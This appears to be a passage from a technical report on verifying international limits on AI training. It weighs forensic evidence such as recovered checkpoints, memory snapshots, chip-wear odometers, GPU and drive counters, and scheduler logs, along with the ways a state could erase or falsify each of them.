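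An unencrypted fragment may be recognisable as part of some model. Most trained weights are close to zero, so their bytes follow a different pattern from those of text, video or program code. Fragments of the running averages are more informative because a finished model doesn't need them. A long series of tiny numbers with no negative values could come from the averages of squares, which would suggest training rather than inference. This reasoning is based on how the files are built, and an inspector would want tests on real storage before using it to accuse a government.

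Neither kind of fragment shows whether the training was forbidden. Either could come from a permitted run or from a model that someone downloaded. Research on whole models suggests that a fragment's origin would be hard to trace. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes software, called Zen, that matches a recovered model to the public model it was built from. Zen identified the right origin for all 21 models in the test, including Meta's Llama 3, even when developers had changed as much as 83.3% of the model. But it had to compare program code too, because weights, layer names and structure alone were not enough. A fragment from a deleted file comes with no code, and a model that a government trained from scratch may have no public ancestor.

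If the Prover gives the Verifier hashes of all its permitted checkpoints as it saves them, inspectors can rule out any recovered data that matches the list. The Prover would have to hash small blocks separately, because a recovered file missing even one byte would not match a hash of the whole file. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, roughly the size of a page in many of the flash chips that Wei and colleagues studied, a full checkpoint needs 3.4 billion hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 109 gigabytes, less than 1% of the checkpoint's size.

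A fragment that matches the list belongs to a permitted file, but one that looks like weights and matches nothing needs an explanation. This works only if the list includes the temporary checkpoints that operators normally delete without a record, and if the storage system hasn't compressed or rearranged the data in ways the Verifier can't reproduce. Otherwise honest operators would trigger many false alarms.

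### Recovering models from memory

A running model has to be in the machines' working memory, usually unencrypted, even if every drive is encrypted. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents software that rebuilds a model from a snapshot of that memory. The software first searches the main memory for the objects that describe the model's layers, then follows their references to the weights, which are often in the GPU's separate memory. It needs those descriptions because the GPU stores the weights as unbroken runs of numbers, with nothing to mark where one array ends and the next begins.

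Oygenblik and colleagues tested 30 models, covering five types in three versions each of two popular programming frameworks. They took the snapshots 10 to 120 seconds after using each model. The software recovered every weight, and each rebuilt model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took from just over a minute to about six hours. In another experiment, the researchers took ten snapshots five minutes apart while two models kept training, and the software recovered the current version each time.

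The second experiment is closer to what a Verifier needs, since it captured training in progress. But the largest model had only about 95 million weights and ran on one consumer GPU. The example run's model is more than 10,000 times larger. Its training state alone would fill 175 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or about 22 machines with eight accelerators each. Inspectors would need snapshots from all of those machines and would have to fit the parts together. The experiments also don't show how long a model remains readable after its program ends and another job starts using the same memory.

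The method requires the Prover's machines to be reasonably ordinary. Secure enclaves, or protected regions of memory, can prevent investigators from taking the snapshot. *Achieving Zen* likewise assumes that the snapshot is unaltered and that encryption in the memory hardware doesn't interfere. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledge that a determined opponent could defeat the 2024 software by rewriting the programs that control the GPU, which they consider outside the scope of their work. Rewriting those programs would be a lot of work for a company that wants to hide a faulty product, but a state with its own engineers could probably do it.

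Data in working memory (DRAM) lasts a much shorter time once the power is off. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, usually within seconds or minutes at room temperature and more slowly when cooled. Researchers have used this delay to read memory from computers that had just lost power. Wei and colleagues mention this technique, called a "cold boot" attack. Someone has to be at the machine almost immediately, so even the one-hour freeze under New START would come too late if the Prover switched the machines off. Memory is therefore mainly useful to inspectors who are already in the building.

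### Missing and replaced drives

A Verifier could list every drive in a data center by serial number and check the list at each visit. Unlike a deleted file, a removed drive would show up as missing, much like nuclear material that a state has taken from a store. The inventory would make it harder for the Prover to remove drives before an inspection.

Routine drive failures could hide the removal of evidence. If a site has 10,000 drives and 1% fail each year, the operator replaces about 25 every 90 days. An inspector would be suspicious if a thousand drives disappeared, but the finished model fits on one drive, and one extra replacement would attract no attention. Operators also have good reasons to destroy a failed drive instead of keeping it. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that destruction may be the simplest and cheapest choice for a drive that nobody will reuse, and they include a sample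 certificate for recording each erasure. Because the Prover would fill in the certificate itself, it would offer little independent evidence.

An agreement could instead require operators to keep failed drives under seal until the next visit. A missing drive would then be a breach, whatever had been on it. The burden would be modest, about 25 drives per interval in the example. However, the Verifier would still have to accept that some sealed drives were too damaged to read. Seals and hidden marks would also be necessary, because a state may be able to copy a label or change the serial number that a drive reports.

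Even a perfect inventory covers only the drives listed in it. The Prover can copy the weights to an undeclared drive, take that drive away, and erase the declared ones in place. An inventory therefore restrains the Prover only if erasing a drive in place is difficult or suspicious. Erasing an encrypted drive is neither, unless the rules require drives to be readable or their keys to be deposited.

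| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files on magnetic disks | The Prover | Minutes to hours | Until the system reuses the space, possibly years on an idle disk |
| Deleted files on unencrypted flash drives | The Prover | Seconds if TRIM or a built-in erase command works properly | Until garbage collection, perhaps seconds with TRIM and weeks without it |
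| Files on encrypted drives | The Prover, and anyone with a copy of the key | Under a second if there is only one key | As long as the files and a key survive |
| Forgotten copies and backups | The Prover or its contractors | As long as it takes to find them all | Months or years |
| Models in working memory | The Prover | Seconds to minutes after the power goes off | Until another job reuses the memory |
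| Drive inventory | The Verifier | The Prover can't erase it | As long as the Verifier keeps it |

A Prover can also falsify stored data, for example by filling a suspicious gap with old checkpoints from a permitted run. File dates don't prevent this, because whoever controls the computer can set them. The Verifier could use block hashes it already holds to detect a checkpoint that the Prover invented or altered later, but not a genuine permitted checkpoint moved into the gap, because its hashes would still match. Inspectors could detect a swapped drive only if they had marked the original in a way that the Prover couldn't copy.

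## Laboratory measurements of chip wear

A Prover can make an encrypted drive unreadable in under a second, but it has no comparable way to reset the accelerators that did the training. Use slows their transistors slightly, and part of the slowing is permanent. Engineers measure this wear to predict when chips will fail and to catch dealers who sell used chips as new. A Verifier has a harder problem, because permitted work also wears the accelerators in a data center, and a month of hidden training adds to that existing wear.

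### How use ages a transistor

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, passes a threshold. A very thin insulating layer lies under the gate, and most wear happens in or around that layer.

*Bias temperature instability* (BTI) occurs while the transistor is on. The voltage across the insulator creates defects and traps electric charge, which raises the threshold voltage and slows switching. Heat and higher voltage speed up this damage, and some of it reverses when the transistor turns off. Singh (2018), in *Compact Degradation Sensors for Monitoring NBTI and Oxide Degradation*, notes that part of this recovery is immediate, so an instrument that interrupts the stress must take its reading quickly.

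*Hot-carrier injection* occurs when the transistor switches and fast-moving charges enter the insulator. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (Vakil, Niknia and colleagues, 2020) states that these charges remain there. The damage grows with each switch and does not recover at rest as BTI damage does.

In *electromigration*, current gradually pushes metal atoms along a wire until the wire thins in places and may break. The damage is largely permanent, but Vakil and colleagues regard BTI and hot carriers as the main reasons circuits slow down, and the usual sensors measure those two effects.

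BTI is fastest at the start. The slowing after a time t roughly follows

slowing = B × t^n,

where B depends on temperature and voltage, and n is well below 1. Lu and Jenkins (2012), in *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors*, give a theoretical value for n of about 0.16 and fitted 0.174 to a server in ordinary use. With n = 0.174, the first 29 days cause 64% of the wear of the whole first year.

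### Odometers and fuses

Microprocessors have no gauge that shows how worn they are, as Keane and Kim (2011), in *Transistor Aging*, point out. A silicon odometer is a small circuit designed to provide one. It uses ring oscillators, each of which is an odd number of inverters joined in a loop. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so the signal in such a loop never settles. It flips back and forth at a frequency of

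f = 1/(2 × m × d),

where m is the number of inverters and d is the delay in each. As the transistors age, d grows and f falls. The odometer then works as follows:

1. The designer places two identical ring oscillators next to each other on the chip.
2. One of them, the stressed oscillator, runs whenever the chip has power. The other, the reference, stays off and hardly ages.
3. At intervals, a control circuit turns on the reference for a fraction of a millisecond and measures both frequencies.
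4. The circuit compares the two. A change in temperature or voltage affects both oscillators almost equally, so it largely cancels out.
5. An engineer uses a wear model to convert the remaining difference into hours of use.

Kim and colleagues introduced this design in a conference paper, *Silicon odometer* (2007), and a journal article the next year. Their circuit measures the beat between the two oscillators, the rate at which they drift in and out of step, rather than counting each one's cycles separately. If the stressed oscillator runs 1% slower than the reference, the two come back into step every 100 cycles. If it slows by another 0.01%, they do so every 99 cycles. A count of about 100 cycles can therefore reveal a change of 0.01%, compared with about 1% for the same count on a single oscillator. On a test chip, the method detected delays 50 times smaller than earlier techniques could.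 *An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB* describes a later version that takes a reading in under a microsecond and separates the two kinds of transistor wear by stressing one oscillator with both and another with BTI alone.

The last step is the least reliable because, with n = 0.174, the number of hours is proportional to the slowing raised to the power of 5.7. A chip that wears 10% faster than the model assumes would appear to have run about 73% longer than it did.

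Fuse sensors avoid this conversion by counting clock cycles or some other sign of activity. They periodically record the total by permanently changing a tiny link in the chip, which is either a fuse that breaks a connection or an antifuse that makes one. Zhang and Tehranipoor designed both antifuse sensors and ring-oscillator sensors for detecting recycled chips. The links don't recover when the chip is idle, and heat doesn't distort the count. If the chip changes one link per day of operation, 29 days of training changes 29 links. The counter is the weak point, because any work it fails to register goes unrecorded.

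### Measurements on machines in service

IBM built odometers into the processors of its z196 servers and collected readings every week. Lu and Jenkins found that a single oscillator's frequency changed by about 1% for every 10 millivolts of supply voltage, far more than a month of wear would change it. Comparing the oscillator with a reference oscillator removed most of that noise. In 50 readings taken a few milliseconds apart, the ratio of the two frequencies had a standard deviation of 0.015%.

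Lu and Jenkins then followed two customers' systems for about 500 days. Both slowed as the formula predicts, but one wore faster, which is consistent with its running 80 millivolts higher and 13 degrees hotter. They could not measure wear from the beginning, because IBM had already stressed and tested the chips before installing them. They also could not distinguish BTI from hot-carrier damage with their circuit.

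The largest set of field measurements comes from a particle accelerator near Hamburg. *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor* (Lanzieri, Butkowski et al., 2024) covers 298 FPGAs, chips whose internal wiring the user can reconfigure, after seven years of service. The oscillators used to measure the chips' speed slowed by a median of 0.05% over six months, and by 0.064% in a separate series with readings every two hours for 280 days. More than 90% of the oscillators slowed in the six-month comparison, but a few sped up, possibly because new firmware had moved work away from worn areas and let them recover.

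Data-center GPUs have newer transistors and draw far more power than the chips in these experiments, so they may wear at different rates. The oscillators would also need upkeep during years of service. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of ways to make chips last longer, recommends recalibrating periodically to confirm that a change in frequency comes only from aging.

### Dating chips that have no sensor

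Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, knew of no systems with age-detecting circuits, although IBM had already put its monitors in the z196. Their method uses SRAM, the fast memory on a chip, and needs neither a sensor nor a factory measurement. Each SRAM cell contains two inverters that keep each other's output fixed, and when the power comes on, small differences between them determine whether the cell starts as 0 or 1. A cell that has held a 0 for a long time becomes more likely to start as a 1. Because programs store more 0s than 1s, a used chip tends to start with too many 1s.

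Williams and colleagues ran typical programs on small microcontrollers at high temperature and voltage, so that 156 hours represented about five years of use. They applied the measured changes to a simulated population of 1,000 new and 1,000 used chips. After five simulated years, the method classified 84.1% of chips correctly without knowledge of the program and 92.0% with it. After about five months, the figures were 72.9% and 82.8%. After one month, the method was close to useless. Guessing would classify 50% of chips correctly, and the method reached only 64.9% even when every cell had held the same value throughout.

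The method would probably do worse on accelerators that train models. When the researchers filled the memory with English text, which has a more even mix of 0s and 1s, accuracy after five simulated years was between 64% and 70%. Training also constantly changes the contents of on-chip memory, so few cells would hold one value for long.

Vakil and colleagues proposed comparing two groups of circuits on the same chip, one that their model predicts will age a lot and one that it predicts will age little. The difference in delay between the groups indicates wear, so no unused chip is needed for comparison. They tested the method only in simulation, on five circuit designs aged at 125 °C. In the detailed results, the gap between the groups averaged about 28 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) after one month and about 70 after twelve, though the paper's text gives 29 and 72. The method labels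 a chip as used when the gap reaches 10 picoseconds, so it identified every simulated used chip after one month.

But those chips were new at the start. Between the ninth and twelfth months, each month widened the average gap by only 3 to 9 picoseconds, less than the threshold for calling a chip used. A Verifier would also need the chip's detailed design files, which the manufacturer might refuse to share.

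### Testing for 29 days of hidden training

Suppose that each of the 100,000 accelerators in the 29-day example run has an IBM-style odometer, wears according to the formula with n = 0.174, and slows by 1% in its first year. This rate is an assumption, though Lu and Jenkins do expect BTI to weaken the current through transistors by a few percent over five to ten years. The run then slows the stressed oscillator by the following amounts:

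| Wear before the run | Further slowing in 29 days |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64% |
| Factory testing equivalent to 30 days of use | 0.08% |
| One year of use | 0.013% |
| Three years of use | 0.006% |

The scatter of a single IBM reading was 0.015%, so an inspector could easily recognize the run on a new chip, even one that had been through factory testing. On a chip with a year of wear, the change is about as large as the scatter. Averaging 50 readings would reduce the scatter to roughly 0.002% if the errors were independent, and averaging over thousands of chips would reduce it further. The seven-year-old FPGAs in Hamburg slowed by about 0.007% per 29 days, which suggests that the last row is the right order of magnitude.

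The main obstacle is therefore voltage and temperature rather than random error, because they change the actual rate of wear, and the reference oscillator can't correct for that. Suppose inspectors take readings 90 days apart. The Prover says its chips worked for 61 days and were switched off for the other 29, but they worked for all 90. The wear from those 90 days looks the same as the wear from 61 days at a higher voltage. In the model of accelerated aging that Williams and colleagues used, a chip ages at a rate proportional to the 14th power of voltage. A voltage increase of 2.8%, or about 25 millivolts on a chip that runs at 0.9 volts, would explain the discrepancy. The voltages of IBM's two systems differed by more than three times that amount.

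Averaging over many chips doesn't help if they all ran at the higher voltage. The Verifier would need a trustworthy history of voltage and temperature, but the Prover's monitoring software normally produces that history.

Telling training from other heavy work is even harder. If the Prover declared 90 days of inference but replaced 29 of them with training, the chip would work the same number of hours, so only a difference in heat, voltage or switching could affect the wear. If training wore the chip 10% faster than inference, the extra slowing on a one-year-old chip would be about 0.001%, and a slightly warmer room could cause the same slowing. The available measurements give no reason to think that wear could distinguish training from inference.

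### What wear can contradict

Wear can't establish what a chip was used for, but it can contradict a claim that the chip stood idle. The experiments support this when the chip is claimed to have been off or in storage. Lanzieri and colleagues report that in their earlier work, FPGAs in service had aged significantly more than those in storage. The evidence would be most convincing for new accelerators that a Prover claims to have kept in a warehouse as spares, because so much of the wear occurs in the first weeks of use.

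IBM's odometer is less convincing for chips that were switched on but idle, because its stressed oscillator runs and wears whenever the chip has power. An odometer for verification would have to stress its oscillator only when the arithmetic units are working. This seems feasible, since IBM's design lets engineers vary how much of the time the oscillator runs, but chipmakers would have to build it into future accelerators.

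A Prover that expects the Verifier to measure chip wear can also claim that the chips were running inference rather than sitting idle. But then it has to account for 2.9 million chip-days of work. Wear is thus more useful as a check on compute accounting than as evidence of training. Fuses could provide the same check with less uncertainty, and so could digital hour and energy counters if the Verifier could trust them.

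### Imprints of data

Evidence of purpose would have to come from the data itself, and chips sometimes keep a physical imprint of it. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) showed that one customer of a cloud service could recover an earlier customer's data from an FPGA, even after the provider had wiped it. A wire that carries a constant 1 ages its transistors differently from one that carries a constant 0. The researchers could tell which value a wire had held by timing signals along it.

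The researchers first tested a new board at 60 °C, holding 64 wires at fixed values for 200 hours. On wires with a delay of 1,000 picoseconds, the imprint changed the timing by 1 to 2 picoseconds. On cloud FPGAs that had probably been in use for years, the change was at most 0.2 picoseconds, which was still enough to distinguish 1s from 0s. When the researchers reversed the values on the new board, the imprints of 1s disappeared in 30 to 50 hours, while those of 0s took more than 200 hours. Imprints may last longer without power. Drewes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used a more precise laboratory instrument to recover data from a board after 922 hours of exposure and several weeks without power.

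This technique is poorly suited to training runs. An imprint takes many hours of constant data to form, and the example run updates its weights about every 2.5 seconds. The attack also requires knowing where the data was on the chip and having a timing sensor there. A customer can load that sensor onto an FPGA but can't add it to a GPU, because a GPU's wiring is fixed. Data that stays constant, such as an encryption key, is a more plausible target.

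### Replaced chips and false readings

If a Prover replaced worn accelerators with fresh ones before a visit, inspectors with earlier readings would have a good chance of noticing. During the Hamburg study, the operators replaced one board with another from a different facility, and the new board's measured frequency differed from the old one's by 11.24%, more than a hundred times the largest typical change from six months of wear. Manufacturing differences give each chip its own pattern of fast and slow areas, so it would be hard to find a substitute that matched at a hundred points.

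A changed pattern proves only that someone replaced the chip, so operators would have to keep failed accelerators for inspection, as they would failed drives. Replacing 100,000 accelerators is much more expensive and conspicuous than removing a drive. It would be cheaper to evade inspection by training on accelerators that the Verifier has never listed, which leaves no wear on the declared ones.

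The Prover could also falsify the reading without altering the chip. IBM's firmware controls the measurement and collects the results, and a Prover that controlled similar firmware could report any result. Inspectors would need to take the reading with their own equipment, or have the chip sign it with a key that the Prover can't access. Vakil and colleagues describe a related design that stores the oscillator's original frequency on the chip with a digital signature, so that nobody can change the stored value unnoticed.

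| Trace | Who holds it | How fast the Prover can erase it | How long it lasts if left alone | Whether falsification shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing of an odometer | The Prover, in the chip | Part recovers at rest, starting at once; no quick way to remove the rest is known | Probably years for the permanent part | A replaced chip shows against earlier readings; false firmware reports may not |
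| Fuse or antifuse record | The Prover, in the chip | It can't restore a changed link, only replace the chip | The life of the chip | Missing counts may not show |
| Start-up pattern of SRAM | The Prover, in the chip | Williams and colleagues estimate a week per chip to mask five years of use, or 2.8 years where a regulator fixes the voltage | Accuracy fell by about 7% after six weeks without power | Masking may not show |
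| Imprint of constant data | The Prover, in the chip | Days to weeks | Hours to weeks, depending on the chip and the instrument | Unknown |

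## Device counters and scheduler logs in working data centers

An inspector who estimates hours of use from chip wear needs a model of how transistors age. Servers already keep more direct records of use. Accelerators count memory errors, drives count the bytes they write, and the scheduler can list every job. Engineers designed these records to find faults and divide up costs. Many disappear at the next restart, and the operator's administrators can change most of the rest.

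### Counters in accelerators

Some NVIDIA GPU counters are kept by the driver, the software that controls the GPU. They reset to zero whenever the driver reloads, which happens at least every time the machine restarts. Others are stored in the InfoROM, a small memory on the GPU's circuit board that keeps its contents without power.

| GPU record | Effect of reloading the driver | Capacity and overwriting |
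|---|---|---|
| Energy used | Returns to zero | A single running total |
| Memory errors since the driver loaded | Returns to zero | Running totals |
| Memory errors over the GPU's life | None | Running totals; NVIDIA's management tool can't clear them on recent GPUs |
| Repaired rows of memory | None | Up to 512 |
| Time with the driver loaded | None | About 136 years, if the counter has 32 bits |
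| Statistics for each program | Erased, and recording turns off | A fixed number of programs; new entries replace the oldest |

The energy counter would be the most useful of these to a Verifier, but it is one of the easiest to lose. According to NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption*, it gives the millijoules used since the driver last reloaded. An H100 that draws its full 700 watts throughout the 29-day example run uses about 490 kilowatt-hours, several times as much as an idle one. A single restart after the run erases that total. Honest operators restart machines too, so a low reading proves neither that the GPU was idle nor that the operator hid a run.

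Memory errors leave a more durable record. The management tool reports volatile counts, which cover the time since the driver loaded, and aggregate counts, which cover the GPU's whole life, according to NVIDIA's manual. Administrators can use the tool to clear both on older GPUs, but they cannot use it to clear the aggregate counts on GPUs of the Ampere generation (2020) or later.

These GPUs also repair their own memory by permanently redirecting data from an unreliable row of memory cells to a spare row. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* gives a limit of 512 such repairs per GPU. If a section of memory runs out of spares, a repair for a serious error can replace one for a minor error, so even the record of these repairs can lose entries.

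Most GPUs go a month without a serious memory fault, but a large cluster will have many such faults. In 2024 Meta reported 72 interruptions from faulty GPU memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, the example run would have about 240. If each fault left a permanent entry, an inspector who had read the counts at the previous visit would find new entries on a few hundred of the 100,000 GPUs. Those entries would contradict a claim that all the GPUs had been switched off, but they wouldn't show whether the GPUs had been used for forbidden training or permitted work.

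A newer counter measures time directly. NVIDIA's *nvmlBBXTimeData_v1_t Struct Reference* (2026) defines it as the total number of seconds the GPU has had the driver loaded, and NVIDIA's *Change Log* shows that the company added a way to read it between versions 590 and 595 of its management library. In a cluster that is always ready for work, the counter rises by about 7.8 million seconds every 90 days, whether the GPUs train models or sit idle. It is more useful for GPUs that the Prover claims to have kept in a warehouse, because the Prover would have to explain the 2.5 million seconds that the example run would add.

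One gauge, found on some NVIDIA GPUs, is more closely tied to the type of work because it tracks wear on circuitry that smooths power swings. Large training runs make a site's power use rise and fall sharply, because thousands of chips compute and then wait for each other in step. In an NVIDIA test, a power supply that stores energy to smooth these swings cut peak demand on the grid by 30% while a language model trained. The GPU management tool shows the percentage of the smoothing circuitry's life that remains, and a sudden fall would suggest work with large power swings. But the operator can leave the smoothing feature off, and permitted training wears the circuitry as much as prohibited training does.

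The driver can also keep statistics for each program that uses the GPU, including how long it ran. Recent versions add up how busy each program kept the GPU. These statistics are the closest thing the GPU has to a history of its work, but according to NVIDIA's *Accounting Statistics*, recording is off by default and turns off again when the driver unloads.

### Bytes written to drives

Drives normally count the hours they have been powered on and the amount of data they have written. NVMe, the standard that most data-center flash drives follow, requires them to keep both counts when the power goes off. The amount written depends on the drive's work, but the hours rise equally fast whether the drive is idle or busy, so they reveal little about a site that never switches its drives off.

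With hourly checkpoints and three copies of each, the example run writes about 29 petabytes in 29 days. Whether that is noticeable depends on how many drives share it and what else they do. Suppose that permitted work writes 3 terabytes a day to each drive, a tenth of the capacity of a 30-terabyte drive. Over 90 days that comes to 270 terabytes per drive, and the checkpoints add the following:

| Time between checkpoints | Number of drives | Added to each drive | Increase over normal writes |
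|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | 175 TB | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 10,000 | 17.5 TB | 6% |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 29 TB | 11% |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 2.9 TB | 1% |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1.2 TB | 0.5% |

A Prover could keep the count low by saving checkpoints less often, but it would then lose more work at each failure. Meta's run had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and a program that saved once a day would hardly progress. Engineers can reduce the lost work by keeping recent checkpoints in the working memory of other machines, which adds nothing to the drives' counters.

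The increases in the table also assume that permitted work continues at its usual rate on other chips. If the hidden run takes over the whole cluster, permitted work stops for 29 days and each of the 1,000 drives misses 87 terabytes of normal writes. Hourly checkpoints replace only a third of that, so each drive's total writes for the interval fall. An inspector would have to look for both increases and decreases, and ordinary changes in workload could explain most of them.

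Reading the training data leaves even less evidence. At four bytes per token, 17 trillion tokens take up 68 terabytes. If the data is spread over 1,000 drives, one pass adds only 68 gigabytes to each drive's count of bytes read.

### Used Seagate drives sold as new

A fraud that came to light in 2025 showed that some drive counters can be falsified. In January a reader of the German technology site heise online bought two 14-terabyte Seagate drives that a retailer had advertised as new. Their standard SMART counters looked normal. But Seagate's server drives keep a second log called FARM (Field Accessible Reliability Metrics), which recorded 10,000 and 15,000 hours of use. The reader ordered replacements from another dealer, and those had run for 22,000 hours. Seagate confirmed that SMART values can be reset and that the FARM hours were probably correct, according to heise online's *Used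 Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*.

By 30 January, at least fifty readers had reported buying used Seagate hard drives sold as new, according to gHacks' *How to verify Seagate hard drives running hours after used-sold-as-new scandal* (2025). The number soon rose to almost 200. Their drives had run for an average of about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years. heise online's *Hard disk fraud* traced the likely source to Chinese data centers that had used the drives to earn Chia, a cryptocurrency whose returns no longer covered electricity costs.

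TechSpot's *Seagate hard drive scammers figure out how to compromise FARM metrics* recounts that within weeks of the first reports, some sellers had learned to change the hours in the second log, FARM, too. Seagate explained that FARM draws on several internal logs, and that someone with enough knowledge can clear them. heise online's *Even more sophisticated* found one remaining sign of use, the operating time of the individual heads that read and write the disk. At first, a bug in a popular diagnostic program caused it to display this time in seconds instead of hours.

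Reports from later in the year conflict with this account. heise online's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks: No end in sight* describes drives whose extra log still showed almost 20,000 hours, and concludes that the fraudsters had apparently not yet managed to delete this data. Perhaps only some sellers had learned the newer method, or perhaps these drives were old stock.

In May, Malaysian officials and Seagate staff raided a storage room outside Kuala Lumpur where six men reset, cleaned and relabeled used drives. They seized almost 700 Seagate drives and also found drives from Western Digital and Toshiba. Heise online's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives* reports that fraud with those two brands is harder to prove because their drives lack a second log comparable to Seagate's. Most known cases therefore involve Seagate drives, and the true number for the other brands could be much higher.

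The main lesson for a Verifier is that two counters in the same device are not independent. Seagate's firmware writes both logs, and the company resets both when it refurbishes a drive, as heise online's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks: Dozens of readers report suspected cases* notes. The first sellers were caught because they had overlooked FARM. If resellers could falsify the second log within weeks, a state with its own engineers could probably falsify every log inside a drive.

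A copy of a device's log held elsewhere is harder to falsify than the log on the device. *Introduction to HDD Field Accessible Reliability Metrics* (Burnett and Shumway, 2021) describes how Seagate stores daily FARM logs from customers' drives to predict failures. If a stored log from last year showed 20,000 hours and the drive now showed 500, the Verifier would know that someone had reset the counter, however thorough the reset. But the copy has to leave the Prover's control before the Prover alters the original, and a customer can stop sending logs.

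### Management controllers

Most servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own network connection and works even when the server is off. Administrators use it to restart machines remotely and to check temperatures, fans and power supplies. It also keeps an event log of restarts, overheating and hardware faults.

The log is small. Under IPMI, the older standard for these controllers, each entry takes up 16 bytes and the numbering allows fewer than 65,536 entries, though many controllers hold only a few hundred or a few thousand. Redfish, the newer standard, lets the manufacturer choose whether a full log overwrites its oldest entries or stops recording. Either choice can lose evidence, because overwriting can let a run of trivial events displace an important one, and a log that stopped recording when it filled up last year contains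 nothing about last month.

Administrators can clear these logs, but IPMI provides for a record of when each log was last erased, so an inspector might find that thousands of them were erased the night before the visit. This record helps only if the firmware is genuine and the clock is right, and the Prover's administrators can replace the firmware and change the clock.

The controller usually doesn't keep sensor history for long, so operators who want months of temperature or power readings have a central program collect them regularly. The controller is mainly useful to an inspector as a separate way to read other devices. NVIDIA's *User Visible Statistics* lists the GPU's memory repairs among the figures available without going through the server's operating system. If the figure read through the controller differs from the one read through the operating system, something in the server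 is reporting a false number. But both figures come from entries in the InfoROM, not from the memory itself, so if someone had altered the InfoROM, both would be false and still match.

### Scheduler and monitoring records

Hardware counters give only totals, but a single job on 100,000 accelerators for 29 days would be obvious in the scheduler's records. How long those records last depends mostly on settings that the operator chooses:

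| Record | Default retention |
|---|---|
| Finished jobs in the working memory of Slurm, a widely used scheduler | 5 minutes |
| Slurm's accounting database | Indefinite, but the operator has to set the database up |
| Events in Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines | 1 hour |
| Measurements in Prometheus, a common monitoring database | 15 days |
| System messages in the standard Linux journal | Until they fill 10% of the disk or 4 GB, whichever comes first |
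| Administrative actions in Amazon's cloud | 90 days, held by Amazon |

An operator that kept Prometheus's default retention period would have measurements from the example run for at most 15 days after it ended, or 44 days after it began. If visits occur every 90 days, the chance that one falls within those 44 days is 49% for a Prover that starts at a random time. If the Prover starts just after a visit, the measurements will expire before the next one, so it could escape detection without deleting anything.

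Many operators keep records for longer than the defaults. Researchers at Meta analysed eleven months of job records from two Meta clusters, and Alibaba published two months of records from a cluster with more than 6,000 GPUs. These examples show what some large companies had available for research when they had no reason to hide the jobs.

Storage costs don't justify short retention. Suppose a monitoring program takes 50 measurements from each of 100,000 accelerators every 15 seconds, or about 29 billion measurements a day. Prometheus stores each measurement in one to two bytes. At 1.5 bytes each, a year of measurements takes up about 16 terabytes, which fits on a single large drive. An agreement could therefore require operators to keep measurements for a year without noticeably raising their expenses.

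Network and storage logs are patchier. Switches count the bytes passing through each port, but a restart can clear the counts. Flow logs record which machines exchanged data, but much of the traffic between accelerators bypasses the operating system and so doesn't appear in logs kept there. A storage system can record every file a program creates or deletes, but Amazon's main storage service, for example, leaves its access log off until the customer turns it on.

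When a developer rents machines, the cloud company holds some of the evidence. Amazon's cloud, for example, keeps a 90-day record of administrative actions, such as starting a machine, that customers can't delete. For a 29-day run, the entry for starting the machines would expire 61 days after the run ended, and the entry for shutting them down would expire after 90. A state that runs its own data center or controls the cloud company could delete such records.

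### Legal duties to keep records

Laws on advanced AI require some developers to keep records, mainly documents that the developers write themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's training, including the computation, time and energy used. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, agree to keep earlier versions of this documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. The Act's requirement to keep automatic logs for at least six months applies to high-risk AI systems in operation, not to training runs.

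California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the example run is exactly at that threshold. Developers must publish certain safety documents, and if they redact any part, they must keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, required large developers to keep safety protocols and detailed test results while a model was in use and for five years afterward. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's.

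None of these rules requires a developer to keep old checkpoints, scheduler databases or readings from device counters. A company could obey all of them and still delete within weeks most of what an inspector would want. The EU's AI Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, where a government might be most tempted to hide a training run. The laws show that retention periods of five or ten years are politically acceptable for documents. Extending them to a few terabytes of machine records would require new rules but little new equipment.

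### False records and signed readings

An administrator who controls a database can delete a job or change its dates, but this is hard to hide because many other records describe the same events. A deleted job could still appear in the monitoring database, the machines' own journals, the storage logs and the counters on thousands of drives. The Prover would have to make all of them agree, and one forgotten backup could expose the change. Investigations of past activity often depend on contradictions between records.

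A Prover could hide a forbidden training run without forging any records if it gave the run the name of a permitted one. The scheduler would correctly record that 100,000 accelerators worked for 29 days on a job called, say, "climate model". Every counter and log would be consistent with that record, because each would be accurate about the machines, times and volumes of data. These records establish that work took place, but a Verifier would need other evidence, such as a training transcript, to check what the work was.

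Signed telemetry only lets the Verifier check that a reading came from a particular device and that nobody has changed it since. The device signs the reading with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and the Verifier checks the signature with the matching public key. The Verifier also has to include a fresh random number in its request, or the Prover could resend an old reading. Since the H100, NVIDIA's GPUs have been able to sign reports about their firmware and settings. Those reports help a customer confirm that a machine is in a trustworthy state now, but they don't record its past work.

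In December 2025, NVIDIA announced an optional service that reports the usage, configuration and errors of a customer's GPUs to a dashboard hosted by NVIDIA. This puts a copy of the readings outside the operator's building, as Seagate's daily logs do. But customers install the software themselves, so a Prover could leave it off any machines it wanted to hide. A foreign government might also refuse to let an American company hold the data.

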